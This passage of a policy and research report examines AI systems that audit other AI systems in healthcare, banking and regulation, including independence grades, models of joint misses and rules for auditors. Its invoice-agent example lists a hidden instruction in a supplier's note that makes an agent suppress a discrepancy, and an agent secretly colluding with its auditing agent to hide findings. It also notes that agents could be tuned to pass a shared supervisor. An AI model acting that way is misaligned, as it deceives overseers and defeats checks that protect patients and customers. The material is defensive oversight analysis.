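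The evaluator could measure the problem by counting joint misses on its test cases. The January call sets no target for joint misses, but it gives the evaluator a role in refining the measurements.

### How many false flags clinicians could bear

By the end of the second year, ARPA-H wants more than 95% of a clinical agent's actions to be appropriate and fewer than 3% to involve serious errors. The supervisor has to score above 95% on judging the agent's accuracy and above 97% on urgency and risk. If ARPA-H simply counts correct verdicts, a supervisor that approved everything could meet the accuracy target, because more than 95% of the actions would be appropriate. The evaluator should therefore report the catch rate and the false-flag rate separately.

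ARPA-H has set no explicit limit on false flags. Its closest target is for the supervisor to recognise more than 95% of high-quality treatment recommendations. If this means 95% of all sound recommendations, the supervisor could wrongly flag up to 5% of them.

For a clinic with 1,000 patients and one proposed action per patient each week, that would mean about 50 false flags a week, which would take a clinician about four hours to review at five minutes each. This seems bearable if the agent makes 30 serious errors a week and the supervisor catches nearly all of them, since more than a third of the flags would be correct. If the agent improved to three errors a week, only about one flag in 18 would be correct, and a busy clinician might start to dismiss flags without reading them.

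### Who answers for a harmful dose

It is unclear who is responsible if the supervisor approves a dose that injures a patient. The call for proposals has no section on liability, and the FAQs do not cover it. The hospital controls the agent and must establish accountable teams, while the supervisor must keep a full log of what the agent does. These rules would help an investigator reconstruct the decision, and they suggest that the hospital would be the first to be held accountable for it.

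But the hospital will have built neither system, and its clinicians may not have seen the order. The agent's developer could point out that the supervisor approved the dose, and Stanford could reply that the developer's agent proposed it. Ghanem and Al-Bander would require a named human to give the final opinion in an audit. Requiring this for every prescription would restore the human review that ADVOCATE is meant to reduce. A hospital could instead name a clinician who is responsible for the supervisor's settings and regularly checks a sample of the actions it approved.

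### What the FDA expects after a device is released

The FDA wants AI devices to remain safe and effective after release, but it is still working out how to monitor them. On 30 September 2025, it asked the public for "current, practical approaches" to measuring how AI devices perform in use (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). It was particularly interested in ways to detect drift, and accepted comments until 1 December. According to an FDA bulletin, the request followed discussions at an advisory committee meeting in November 2024.

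A request for comments places no new duties on manufacturers or hospitals. Nearly a year later, in ARPA-H's September 2026 announcement, Rick Abramson, director of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, still described continuous monitoring of autonomous clinical AI as something the agency was thinking about. Fang and colleagues write that hospitals commonly leave radiology AI tools unmonitored once they are in use. Hospitals that do monitor them usually check small samples afterwards, because radiologists have to label the scans by hand.

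ADVOCATE is partly an attempt to give the FDA a working method. The clinical agents need authorisation as medical devices, and Atman plans to use the *De Novo* route, which is for devices with no equivalent already on the market. ARPA-H wants the FDA to qualify the supervisor as a *medical device development tool*, a category for tools that developers use to evaluate devices. The supervisor could also block a prescription during a patient's treatment, which goes beyond evaluation.

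The supervisor must also be able to send regulators combined data with patients' identities removed. If these data covered only the faults it had flagged, the FDA would learn nothing about faults that both AIs missed. Patients' outcomes could reveal some of these. The hospital trials will record hospital admissions, emergency visits, deaths and other serious harm. If the woman in the example arrived at an emergency department with high potassium, the hospital could trace the dose change and see that the supervisor had approved it. But outcomes are a slow and incomplete check, because many wrong doses cause no visible harm and many patients with heart failure go to hospital even when their treatment is right.

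ARPA-H hopes the supervisor will become the industry's standard tool and strongly prefers that its code be open. Open code would let outside researchers measure which faults the supervisor misses, but it would also let developers tune their agents to pass its checks. If most hospitals used the supervisor, a fault it misses could go undetected at many of them.

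## Banks: AI checks on AI in Hong Kong and the United States

The US health department is paying for one AI supervisor that many hospitals could share. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), is instead encouraging banks to develop their own AI checks. It offers them a "sandbox" where they can test generative AI in a controlled environment, with technical help and feedback from the regulator. US bank regulators have long explained how to challenge a model properly, but their current guidance leaves out generative AI.

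### Hong Kong's "A.I. vs. A.I."

The HKMA runs the sandbox with Cyberport, a government-owned technology hub. The first cohort of ten banks started in January 2025. That April, the HKMA (2025) launched a second cohort to explore what it called "A.I. versus A.I.". Its deputy chief executive, Arthur Yuen, encouraged banks to try using AI in their second and third lines of defence.

Banks conventionally divide risk control into three lines of defence. The first is the staff who take the risks, such as those who approve loans. The second is the risk and compliance departments, which set limits and check those decisions. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other departments' controls work. Suppose a bank's lending staff use a model to write credit assessments. The risk department might use another AI system to check every assessment, and internal audit might use one to plant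 errors and test whether the risk department's system finds them. If all three departments used the same model, an error it could not detect might get past all of them.

In October 2025, the HKMA chose 27 of more than 60 proposed uses of AI, from 20 banks, for the second cohort of its GenA.I. Sandbox (HKMA, 2025). Some banks planned automated quality checks on text that other AI systems had written. Others planned to attack their own systems with simulated deepfakes, to find weaknesses before fraudsters did. *Second cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* lists nine examples, including a team of AI agents that manages a credit portfolio. It does not identify which examples involve one AI system checking another.

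Those trials were due to start in early 2026. The HKMA gave no results from them in its August 2026 announcement of the next programme, Sandbox++. It had set up Sandbox++ that March with Hong Kong's securities, insurance and pension regulators. According to the HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, 30 financial institutions will test 36 uses, mostly AI agents that carry out whole processes such as payments and insurance claims. Some of the pilots will examine how AI can oversee other AI systems' actions. This is harder than checking a draft report because a check on a payment, for example, has to finish before the money leaves.

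### What the first ten banks tried

The HKMA describes the first cohort's 15 uses in *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry*. Some banks instructed a model to check its own work, for example by answering a customer from a product factsheet and then listing the sentences that supported the answer. The HKMA warns that such instructions reduce errors but do not guarantee accuracy. A person or a simple program can still compare the listed sentences with the factsheet.

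The report also explains how to use one language model to judge another. The bank defines its criteria, writes instructions for the judge and analyses the scores. In the HKMA's example, the judge rates a chatbot's reply from 1 to 5 on fairness, stereotyping and inclusivity, with a short reason for each score. None of these steps tests the judge on replies with known faults, so a bank that followed them would not learn how many unfair replies the judge misses.

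Having a judge assess one reply at a time also doesn't show whether another customer would have got a better one. One bank addressed this by asking its chatbot pairs of questions that were identical except for one attribute, such as the customer's age or gender. It removed any mention of the attribute from the replies, then compared them using simple measures of text similarity and a language model that assessed tone and clarity. This method relies less on the judge's standard of fairness, because a difference between the two replies is itself evidence of unequal treatment. However, it would not detect a wrong answer that the chatbot gave to every customer.

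Another bank trained a small model to find investment opportunities in financial news. A large language model wrote the annotations used to train it, and a large model also judged whether each new version was better than the last. The HKMA does not say whether the same large model did both. On 500 test articles, the judge rated the final version's reasoning better about 70% of the time. The bank also calculated a "hit rate" by comparing the small model's analysis with a large model's. If the large model was wrong about how a tariff affects shipbuilders and the small model copied the mistake, the hit rate would go up. To detect the mistake, the bank would have to compare both analyses with an expert's or with what later happened to the companies.

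Even comparing an AI's work with that of experts can miss factual errors. A third bank trained an Alibaba model to draft reports on suspicious transactions, and scored the drafts by how closely their wording matched reports written by experts. Training raised the scores from below 0.02 to above 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. But a draft that named the wrong account could score almost as well as a correct one, since nearly all the words would be the same.

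One bank used a model to decide whether information found in a background check concerned its customer or somebody else. The model's "not sure" answers were unreliable, so the bank set an uncertainty threshold, sent cases above it to compliance experts, and used their decisions to improve the model. The experts don't see mistakes the model makes with high confidence, such as classifying a report about a customer's fraud conviction as being about a different person.

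The banks reported large savings, including 30% to 80% less time preparing suspicious transaction reports and case narratives. AI let one bank analyse every case narrative instead of a sample. Users rated 86% of outputs favourably, but a user who has not reopened the file can judge only whether an output looks plausible. The HKMA is also promoting the technology it reports on, so an outside evaluator's count of missed errors would be more persuasive.

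### Effective challenge in US guidance

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out how banks should check their models in guidance known as SR 11-7. The guidance's central idea is *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed.

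The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which adopted the guidance in 2017, explains in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives when they work separately from the model's developers and their pay rewards good criticism. They need the technical knowledge to criticise the model and enough authority for the bank to act on what they find. The FDIC adds that a model's users make poor challengers, because they are less likely to question results that benefit them.

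Suppose a bank estimates how many borrowers will default using data from years without a recession. A loan officer whose bonus depends on lending volume has little reason to object if the estimates are too low. A validator in the risk department can recognise the gap in the data, but the challenge is effective only if the validator can also make the bank adjust the model or limit its use.

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and the OCC had said that the old guidance was being applied more strictly than intended, especially at small banks.

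| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides effective challenge | "Objective, informed parties" | "Individuals" |
| What they need | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing in the organisation |
| Intended banks | In the FDIC's version, generally those with at least $1 billion in assets | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

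Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the 2026 guidance, though they can still act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Under the guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk department. This gives banks more freedom to use unconventional reviewers but weakens the case for insisting on a separate team.

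The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain covered. If a bank uses a language model to check a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance applies to the scoring model but not to the language model. The agencies leave each bank to decide, through its own risk management, what controls such a tool needs.

Commentators disagree about how much difference the exclusion makes. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now work out many AI problems for themselves. A second opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, replies that regulators' existing risk management expectations still apply. The second view is stronger where a separate rule governs the decision. The Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*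 points out that a US lender must give an applicant the specific main reasons for a refusal, whatever software it used. An auditor can sample refusals and check whether the stated reasons match the actual ones.

In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of AI. The agencies were still planning this request in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). By then, examiners had started asking about AI during routine inspections, as PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June.

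The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems left out of the April guidance. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", a term taken from an executive order. One of its 16 components is internal audit and independent challenge. The OCC suggests that banks could base the strength of their controls on the harm a system might do, not on how advanced it is. A simple program that can make payments may therefore need more checking than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The framework sets no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), so banks still have considerable freedom to decide who or what should challenge their AI agents.

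### Whether a second AI system can provide effective challenge

One argument for using AI to audit AI is that the systems produce too much output for human validators to review. Another is that software earns no bonus from approving loans. The method also has a precedent in the 2026 guidance, which lists comparison with other models as a practical way to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. A bank can easily test an auditing system's competence by planting known faults and counting how many it finds, a test few banks would run as often on their human staff.

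Influence is the hardest condition for an AI system to meet. A bank can let an auditing system block a payment, but the system cannot make the head of lending withdraw a profitable model. It has only the powers that managers give it, and they can raise its threshold when it blocks too much. The 2026 guidance also suggests that this role is meant for people, because it refers to "individuals" with standing in the organisation.

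Another difficulty is that effective challenge concerns a model's assumptions as well as its outputs. In the recession example, an auditing system could confirm that the bank had calculated every estimate correctly without questioning the choice of years. A language model could probably notice the missing recession if the bank gave it the documentation for the model being audited and asked what was wrong with the data. The bank would have to assign that task separately, because a tool that checks individual decisions will not do it.

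Independence is a further problem. Certavixx Technologies argues that effective challenge disappears unnoticed if an auditing system shares models, data or other dependencies with the system it evaluates. The company promotes its own approach to AI assurance, so it has an interest in this argument, but the experiments on joint misses support it. They also show that buying the second model from another developer only partly solves the problem.

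The bank also needs to challenge the auditing system. GARP (2026), an association of risk professionals, notes that SR 11-7 was written when most models stayed unchanged between reviews, but it considers the principle of effective challenge as sound as ever. The bank would need to repeat the planted-fault test whenever a supplier updates the language model behind the auditing system.

An AI system can therefore do much of the analysis for an effective challenge, but it cannot provide the whole challenge. A bank that wants credit for the analysis should be able to show an examiner how many of the lending model's known errors the auditing system caught, and name a person who can stop the bank from using the lending model.

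### When many banks use the same models

A lending model and an auditing system that are good enough for one bank may be dangerous if every bank uses them. Suppose that, for some new type of risky loan, there is a 5% chance that both systems fail to recognise the risk. If 20 banks use different pairs that fail independently, the chance that five or more banks miss the risk is about 1 in 400. If all 20 use the same pair, there is a 5% chance that they all miss it. On average, one bank in 20 misses the risk in either case, but a crisis is much more likely when the banks share the same systems.

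Customers can also suffer when banks use the same model. If five banks each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants, and their errors are independent, all five will refuse only one sound applicant in 100,000. If the banks use the same model on the same information, all five will refuse one in ten. An auditing system that shares the lending model's blind spot will not help these applicants at any of the banks.

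The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined the industry's dependence on a small number of AI suppliers in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025). Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

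These concerns apply to auditing systems as much as to the models that make decisions. Twenty banks could each use a different lending model and still share a weakness if they all bought the same auditing system, which would tend to miss the same kinds of errors at every bank. An outage at the supplier could also leave all the banks without their checks on the same day.

No bank can measure this risk alone. The 2026 US guidance encourages a bank to consider whether its own models rely on the same data or methods, but the bank usually does not know what its competitors use. A supervisor could ask every bank which base model each important decision system uses and which one the system that checks it uses. It could then give several banks the same planted faults and count how many miss each one. The HKMA is well placed to try this because banks already bring their systems to its sandbox. Alibaba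 Cloud was a technology partner in both of the first two cohorts, although that does not show that the banks used the same models.

### Doubts about a human in the loop

Human oversight is the usual safeguard against errors that AI systems share. In Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, a *human in the loop* approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a *human on the loop* monitors the system and can intervene.

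Some senior officials doubt that this safeguard is enough. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB think it is more important that firms keep overall accountability. In its response to an FSB consultation, Certavixx Technologies agrees with the FSB that people cannot monitor AI continuously at scale. It adds that human oversight can fail well before AI reaches that scale, when reviewers come to trust the system and approve its work out of habit.

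Accountability gives managers a reason to look for errors, but they still need a way to find them. Human reviewers who see only the cases that an auditing system has flagged will never see the errors that both systems missed. They also need to read a random sample of the cases that both systems passed. If one in 200 of those decisions is wrong, a reviewer has to read about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and has to recognise the error when reading it. That is feasible for a large bank but a heavy burden for a small one. Finding enough errors to show a pattern takes far longer, so small banks that use the same systems would learn more by pooling their samples.

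### Supervisors' own AI tools

Like banks, supervisors are short of people, and some already use AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications, as Davis reported. The OCC also used AI to help prepare its November framework, which a human then reviewed, edited and approved. It disclosed this in a footnote, without naming the model, and added that AI can make bank supervision more efficient.

A supervisor could also have a model read a bank's validation reports and suggest which ones an examiner should question. Suppose the bank's lending model and auditing system together miss 5% of faults. A supervisor's tool that independently missed 10% of faults would reduce this to 0.5%. But a tool that ran on the same model as the bank's systems and read the same documents might find hardly any of the remaining faults. It would also make the result look more reliable than it was, because the bank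 could say that the supervisor had found nothing wrong.

Using a different model from the bank's would help a supervisor somewhat, but the evidence it can obtain would help more. It can compare a bank's predictions with the defaults that followed, read customers' complaints and see how other banks rated the same borrower. In the loan file with the misread bonus, even a tool that ran on the bank's own model might find the mistake if it had the applicant's tax return. The supervisor should therefore not rely only on summaries written by the bank's AI, which may omit the fact that matters.

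Another weakness of using one tool for every bank is that banks could practise writing reports that it rates favourably. To limit this, the supervisor could keep the tool's instructions and test cases confidential and have examiners read some reports without seeing its assessment.

A supervisor that depends on a model may also find it awkward to criticise that model. If it told banks to stop using the model for credit decisions, it would cast doubt on its own earlier inspections. It could prepare by recording which model it used in each inspection, so that examiners would know which banks to inspect again if a model turned out to have a serious fault.

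## Grading how independent an AI audit is

Rules for auditors usually treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed giving each AI audit three separate grades for independence, each from 0 to 3. The grades cover who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditing and audited systems share, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

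| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two systems share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model and version, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | Anyone, because the evidence is the system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the model's provider, who can rewrite ordinary logs |
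| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited firm hires and pays | At most a cloud host | The provider, by inventing a record before it enters a tamper-evident log |
| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays | No learned component, and each has its own route to the data | Only someone who breaks into the protected hardware |

In a tamper-evident log, the software signs each record and regularly gives an outside party a short code computed from the whole log. If anyone later changes a record, the code no longer matches. Grade 3 also requires protected hardware that certifies which program produced each record, so the provider cannot invent one. The hardware does not show whether the program's answer was right. Logs like these preserve personal data for longer, so Ghanem and Al-Bander would protect only the records that the audit's conclusion depends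 on.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because one weak point is enough for someone to get an undeserved good result. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor uses the same model as the audited system and relies on that system's account of itself, the audit gets a 0.

This rule assumes that the same number means a similar risk on all three scales, which nobody has shown. Splitting one level in two would change some audits' overall grades even if the audits stayed the same.

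Evidence can be incomplete even if nobody has altered it. Joel Hillier of Certisyn, which provides verification infrastructure, tried the grades on the company's own records. Hillier had to exclude 82 of the 3,413 public web addresses in a register because the tool might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped exactly at its limit of about 8 megabytes. A signed record of part of a page is genuine but doesn't show what the rest contained. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the reading finished, which cases it covers and what it leaves out.

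### An agent that matches invoices

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an imaginary AI agent that compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery receipt, flags discrepancies and drafts findings. They consider four faults. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note may make the agent suppress a discrepancy. A duplicate invoice may arrive with altered payee details. An operator may rewrite the log of discrepancies afterwards. The agent and an auditing agent may secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

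They compare three audits:

- **Self-report:** the agent writes a monthly statement about its own work. The grades are 0, 0 and 0.
- **Internal audit:** the company's audit team uses a second agent, with a model from the same family and the same tools, to repeat the matching from ordinary logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1.
- **Outside audit:** an external firm repeats the matching with another developer's model and a fixed rule engine. The logs are tamper-evident and come from protected hardware. The grades are 2, 3 and 3.

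The table shows the modelled probability that each audit finds and reports a fault that the agent itself missed.

| Fault | Self-report | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| Duplicate invoice | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| Rewritten log | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Secret coordination | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of real agents. The model multiplies the probability that the auditing system notices the fault by the probability that the auditors then report it. If the logs could not reveal the fault, the result is zero.

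The internal audit is modelled on the assumption that the auditing system and the agent each miss 10% of faults, and that 90% of the auditing system's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. The auditing system then notices only 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. An internal team is also assumed to report 60% of what it finds, so only 5.9% of those faults are reported. The two zeros follow from a separate assumption, that only tamper-evident logs can reveal a rewritten log or secret coordination.

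For the outside audit, the assumed share of misses with a common cause is 5%, and the firm reports 90% of what it finds. The rule engine always detects the duplicate invoice, and the log's code always exposes the rewriting, so those two results depend only on the reporting rate.

Other reasonable assumptions change the figures a lot. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's own checks, the internal audit's 5.9% ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The outside audit's 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the rule engine does not reduce shared misses on the faults it cannot check.

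The assumption that 90% of misses have a shared cause also looks high compared with the experimental results. It implies an error correlation of about 0.89, whereas Chen measured averages of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on the easier tests. With Chen's figures and miss rates of 10%, the joint-miss formula gives a catch rate of about 42% for an auditor from the same family and 49% for one from another family. The invoice model gives 10% and 51%. An identical copy with the same prompts and tools may share more errors than two models from one family, so its true catch rate could lie between the 10% and 42% estimates. But on Chen's figures, the internal audit would report about 25% of the hidden instructions and duplicate invoices, more than four times as many as in the table.

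This affects how a firm should spend its money. In the model, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model on tamper-evident logs reports 8.9% of the faults it handles worst, while an internal team with different technology and equally good logs reports 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that different technology is worth about six times as much as an outside firm. With Chen's correlation, the outside firm's figure would be about 38%. If the rule engine does not help with faults it cannot check, the internal team's figure would be only 30.6%, and the outside firm would be the better choice.

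The conclusion about logs is much less likely to be wrong, because even a regulator-appointed auditor using entirely different technology could not tell from an ordinary log that the operator had rewritten it.

The overall grade is only a rough guide to the modelled results. Audits with an overall grade of 1 report between 0% and 51.6% of the faults they handle worst. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems. An audit graded 2 on every scale reports 45.8% of the faults it handles worst. The internal team with different technology reports more than that but fails the minimum because of who controls it. A regulator should therefore ask for all three grades rather than set a threshold on the lowest.

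### One different auditor or many similar ones

The formula for systems with a shared part can be extended to several shared parts and any number of auditors. In this *common-shock model*, each shared component has its own probability of making every system miss a fault. If a shared base model does so in 5% of cases and a shared document reader in 2%, the probability that at least one of them does is γ = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. Otherwise, each system misses the fault independently with probability q. For k systems, including the audited one:

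P(all miss) = γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

As with a single shared part, adding similar auditors cannot bring the share of faults that all of them miss below γ. If the audited system and one fully independent auditor each miss 10% of faults, only 1% get past both. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, one such auditor leaves fewer faults undetected than any number of similar ones whenever γ is above 1%. They calculate a γ of about 4.6% from Kohli's panel, which was worth about two effective votes.

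Taiko Toeda of the Tokyo company MOBIUS repeated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations and objected that 4.6% is only an upper bound. They report the objection and accept it. The figure comes from correlations between pairs of judges, and Chen's tests showed that these correlations do not determine how often a whole panel fails.

Toeda's alternative model gives each fault its own difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee did for software. Some faults are very hard to detect, but every system has some chance of detecting them, so the share missed by the whole group falls toward zero as the group grows. Both models fit the same data on pairs of systems.

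| Number of systems, including the audited one | All miss, common-shock model | All miss, difficulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

If the difficulty model is right, eight similar auditors would do slightly better than one fully independent auditor, which leaves 1% of faults undetected. The claim that one different auditor is better than any number of similar ones therefore holds only if there are faults that every similar auditor misses. A hidden instruction that works on a whole model family could plausibly be such a fault, but nobody has measured how common these faults are in audits.

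Toeda also pointed out that a fully independent auditor is an ideal. With the values in the invoice model, an auditor from a different family leaves 4.9% of faults undetected, and one that adds a rule engine leaves 1.4%. Both would miss fewer faults than an unlimited number of copies of the agent, which would leave 9% undetected if the common-shock model and its 90% assumption are right.

Chen's tests give some support for a floor, since all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems. But the models came from 21 providers, so using another developer's model might not have helped with those problems.

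### What a fixed rule can and cannot check

A fixed rule check is an ordinary handwritten program. In an invoice audit, it might look for two invoices with the same order number and compare the payee's bank account with the one on file. It has no base model or training data, so it cannot inherit a language model's blind spots. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note has no effect on it, because it only compares numbers. Anyone can run it again and get the same result.

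A rule-based check can beat a much more capable model at finding faults that its rules cover. In the invoice model, the rule engine detects every duplicate, while a second model from another family detects only 51% of those the agent missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the rule engine no credit for finding hidden instructions. This seems too cautious when the instruction suppresses a simple mismatch, such as a wrong amount, because the rule engine would find the mismatch by itself.

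The check still depends on its data. If the software that reads invoices drops the last page, the agent and the rule engine will both miss whatever was on it. Grade 3 therefore requires a separate route to the data. The agent and the rule engine can also share a mistake in their instructions. Suppose the contract allows no price increases, but the company tells both the agent's developers and the rule engine's programmer to accept differences of up to 5%. Both systems will then accept an invoice that is 4% too high.

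A rule check also finds only the problems its author anticipated. If a manager orders consultancy work that nobody carries out, then signs for its delivery, the purchase order, delivery receipt and invoice all match. A language model might detect that the consultants' report is a copy of an old one.

An auditor made only of fixed rules can get a 3 for shared components even if it checks very little, because that grade covers shared causes of error, not how much the auditor examines. A bank that relies on such an auditor should list which faults its rules cover and use a model or a person to check for the others.

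### What existing rules ask

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and many that form part of medical devices. Article 12, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it does not require protection against tampering. An operator could therefore comply with a log that scores only 1 for evidence. Article 14 requires human oversight, which Ghanem and Al-Bander compare with the human decision at the end of their own procedure.

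The European Commission's *Article 43* covers conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. Providers of biometric systems must use an outside *notified body* unless they have fully applied the relevant standards, in which case they may assess their own systems instead.

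For control, Ghanem and Al-Bander give self-assessment a 1 and assessment by a notified body a 3. The 3 seems generous. Notified bodies must be independent of AI providers, according to a summary in the European Commission's *Article 31*, but Article 43 generally lets the provider choose which one to use. By the proposal's definitions, an auditor that the audited firm selects is closer to a 2. The difference could matter, since audits in the Gujarat experiment became more honest after researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid.

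*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and postponed many of its duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Articles 12 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not name the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but an assessor has little to assess until the requirements apply. The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national assessment bodies.

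The amendment also changes who controls some audits. The EU's AI Office becomes the only supervisor of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body that acts on its behalf, though the provider still pays. The AI Office may also appoint independent auditors to help it supervise. These rules depend on whether one company made both the model and the system built on it, but not on whether the auditor also uses that company's model. They exclude AI in medical devices and some systems that financial institutions provide.

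The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) helps public bodies assess their own AI projects. It suggests that outside experts "independent from the AI project team" do adversarial testing, and that separate teams run other tests to counter groupthink. A project scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. Suppose a team rates a risk's likelihood at 3 and its impact at 4, for a score of 12, then lowers the likelihood to 2 after outside experts find no problem. The score falls to 8 even if the experts tested the system with the same model it runs on and shared its blind spots.

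The table compares these rules with two others that Ghanem and Al-Bander describe. ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023.

| Rule | Asks who controls the auditor | Asks what the two systems share | Asks whether anyone could alter the evidence |
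|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 (logs) | No | No | No, but requires logs |
| AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 43 (assessment) | Yes, but allows self-assessment for most listed uses | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Yes | No | No |
| Local Law 144 | Yes | No | No |
| UK toolkit | Yes | No | No, but asks for logs and preserved records |

Regulators of financial auditors have a more direct interest, because accounting firms already use automated tools to gather evidence. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, Britain's Financial Reporting Council found that none of the six largest UK firms formally monitored how such tools affected audit quality. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board emphasises human supervision of generative AI output. Under the proposal, both regulators would require all three grades whenever an AI agent contributes evidence.

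None of these rules addresses what the auditing and audited systems have in common. The current US bank guidance doesn't either, since it excludes generative AI.

### What a regulator could require now

A sector regulator could ask for much of the missing information through its guidance and inspections. The easiest part to get is each system's *lineage*: its model family and version, training data where the supplier discloses them, tools, safety filters and host. The list should describe what is actually running. Toeda reported on a safety filter that had silently loaded with most of its rules missing, so an auditor relying on its name and version would have been misled.

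To disclose lineage, a bank need only fill in a short form and update it whenever a supplier changes a model. Europe will already require part of this work. The text that the European Commission publishes requires the technical file for a high-risk system to describe any use of other companies' pre-trained systems. The 2026 amendment also allows fines for suppliers that fail to agree in writing on the information a high-risk system's provider needs. These duties cover the audited system but not a separate auditing system.

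Suppliers may object that lineage is a trade secret. A regulator can keep lineage confidential, and Ghanem and Al-Bander would cap an audit's grade for shared components at 1 if a supplier withholds it. A more serious objection is that lineage predicts shared errors poorly, as Chen's tests showed, so a bank might replace an accurate auditing model with a worse one to get a better grade. Lineage is more useful for deciding which pairs of systems to test first.

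The test can use *planted faults*. Someone who knows the business adds faults to copies of real files, runs both systems on them and counts the faults that both miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose such a study, using their four invoice faults and invented log records, to find out whether their grades predict these shared misses.

Planted faults cost more than a form because experts have to write realistic ones. If two systems never both miss the same fault in a test of 300, the regulator can be 95% confident that their joint miss rate on such faults is below 1%. Finding out whether the joint miss rate of similar auditors has a floor takes more work. A standard sample-size calculation suggests that distinguishing the two models in the earlier table would take about 1,300 faults if three systems are tested, but only a little over 100 if nine are.

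The main objection to planting faults is that designers can include only the faults they think of, so the test can miss the ones they overlook. Basing some faults on errors revealed by complaints, defaults or patient harm would help. Suppliers could also train their systems on the test cases, so the regulator would have to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly.

A regulator could also require firms to publish how often an auditing system misses faults and how often it wrongly flags sound work. Toeda showed why the second figure matters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and an auditing system shares all the blind spots behind them. It catches none of the errors but wrongly stops 5% of the sound decisions, or 495. The error rate among the decisions that go through rises from 1% to 1.05%, so the audit has slowed the process and made its output slightly worse. The invoice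 model leaves out false flags, so it always favours more auditing.

To measure the false-flag rate, experts have to confirm that a set of files is sound, which can take longer than planting an error. A small test also leaves the rate uncertain. Certisyn tested its own instrument, which does not audit AI agents, on 60 clean cases and got no false flags, but the true rate could still be almost 5%. When faults are rare, that is high enough for false flags to outnumber correct ones.

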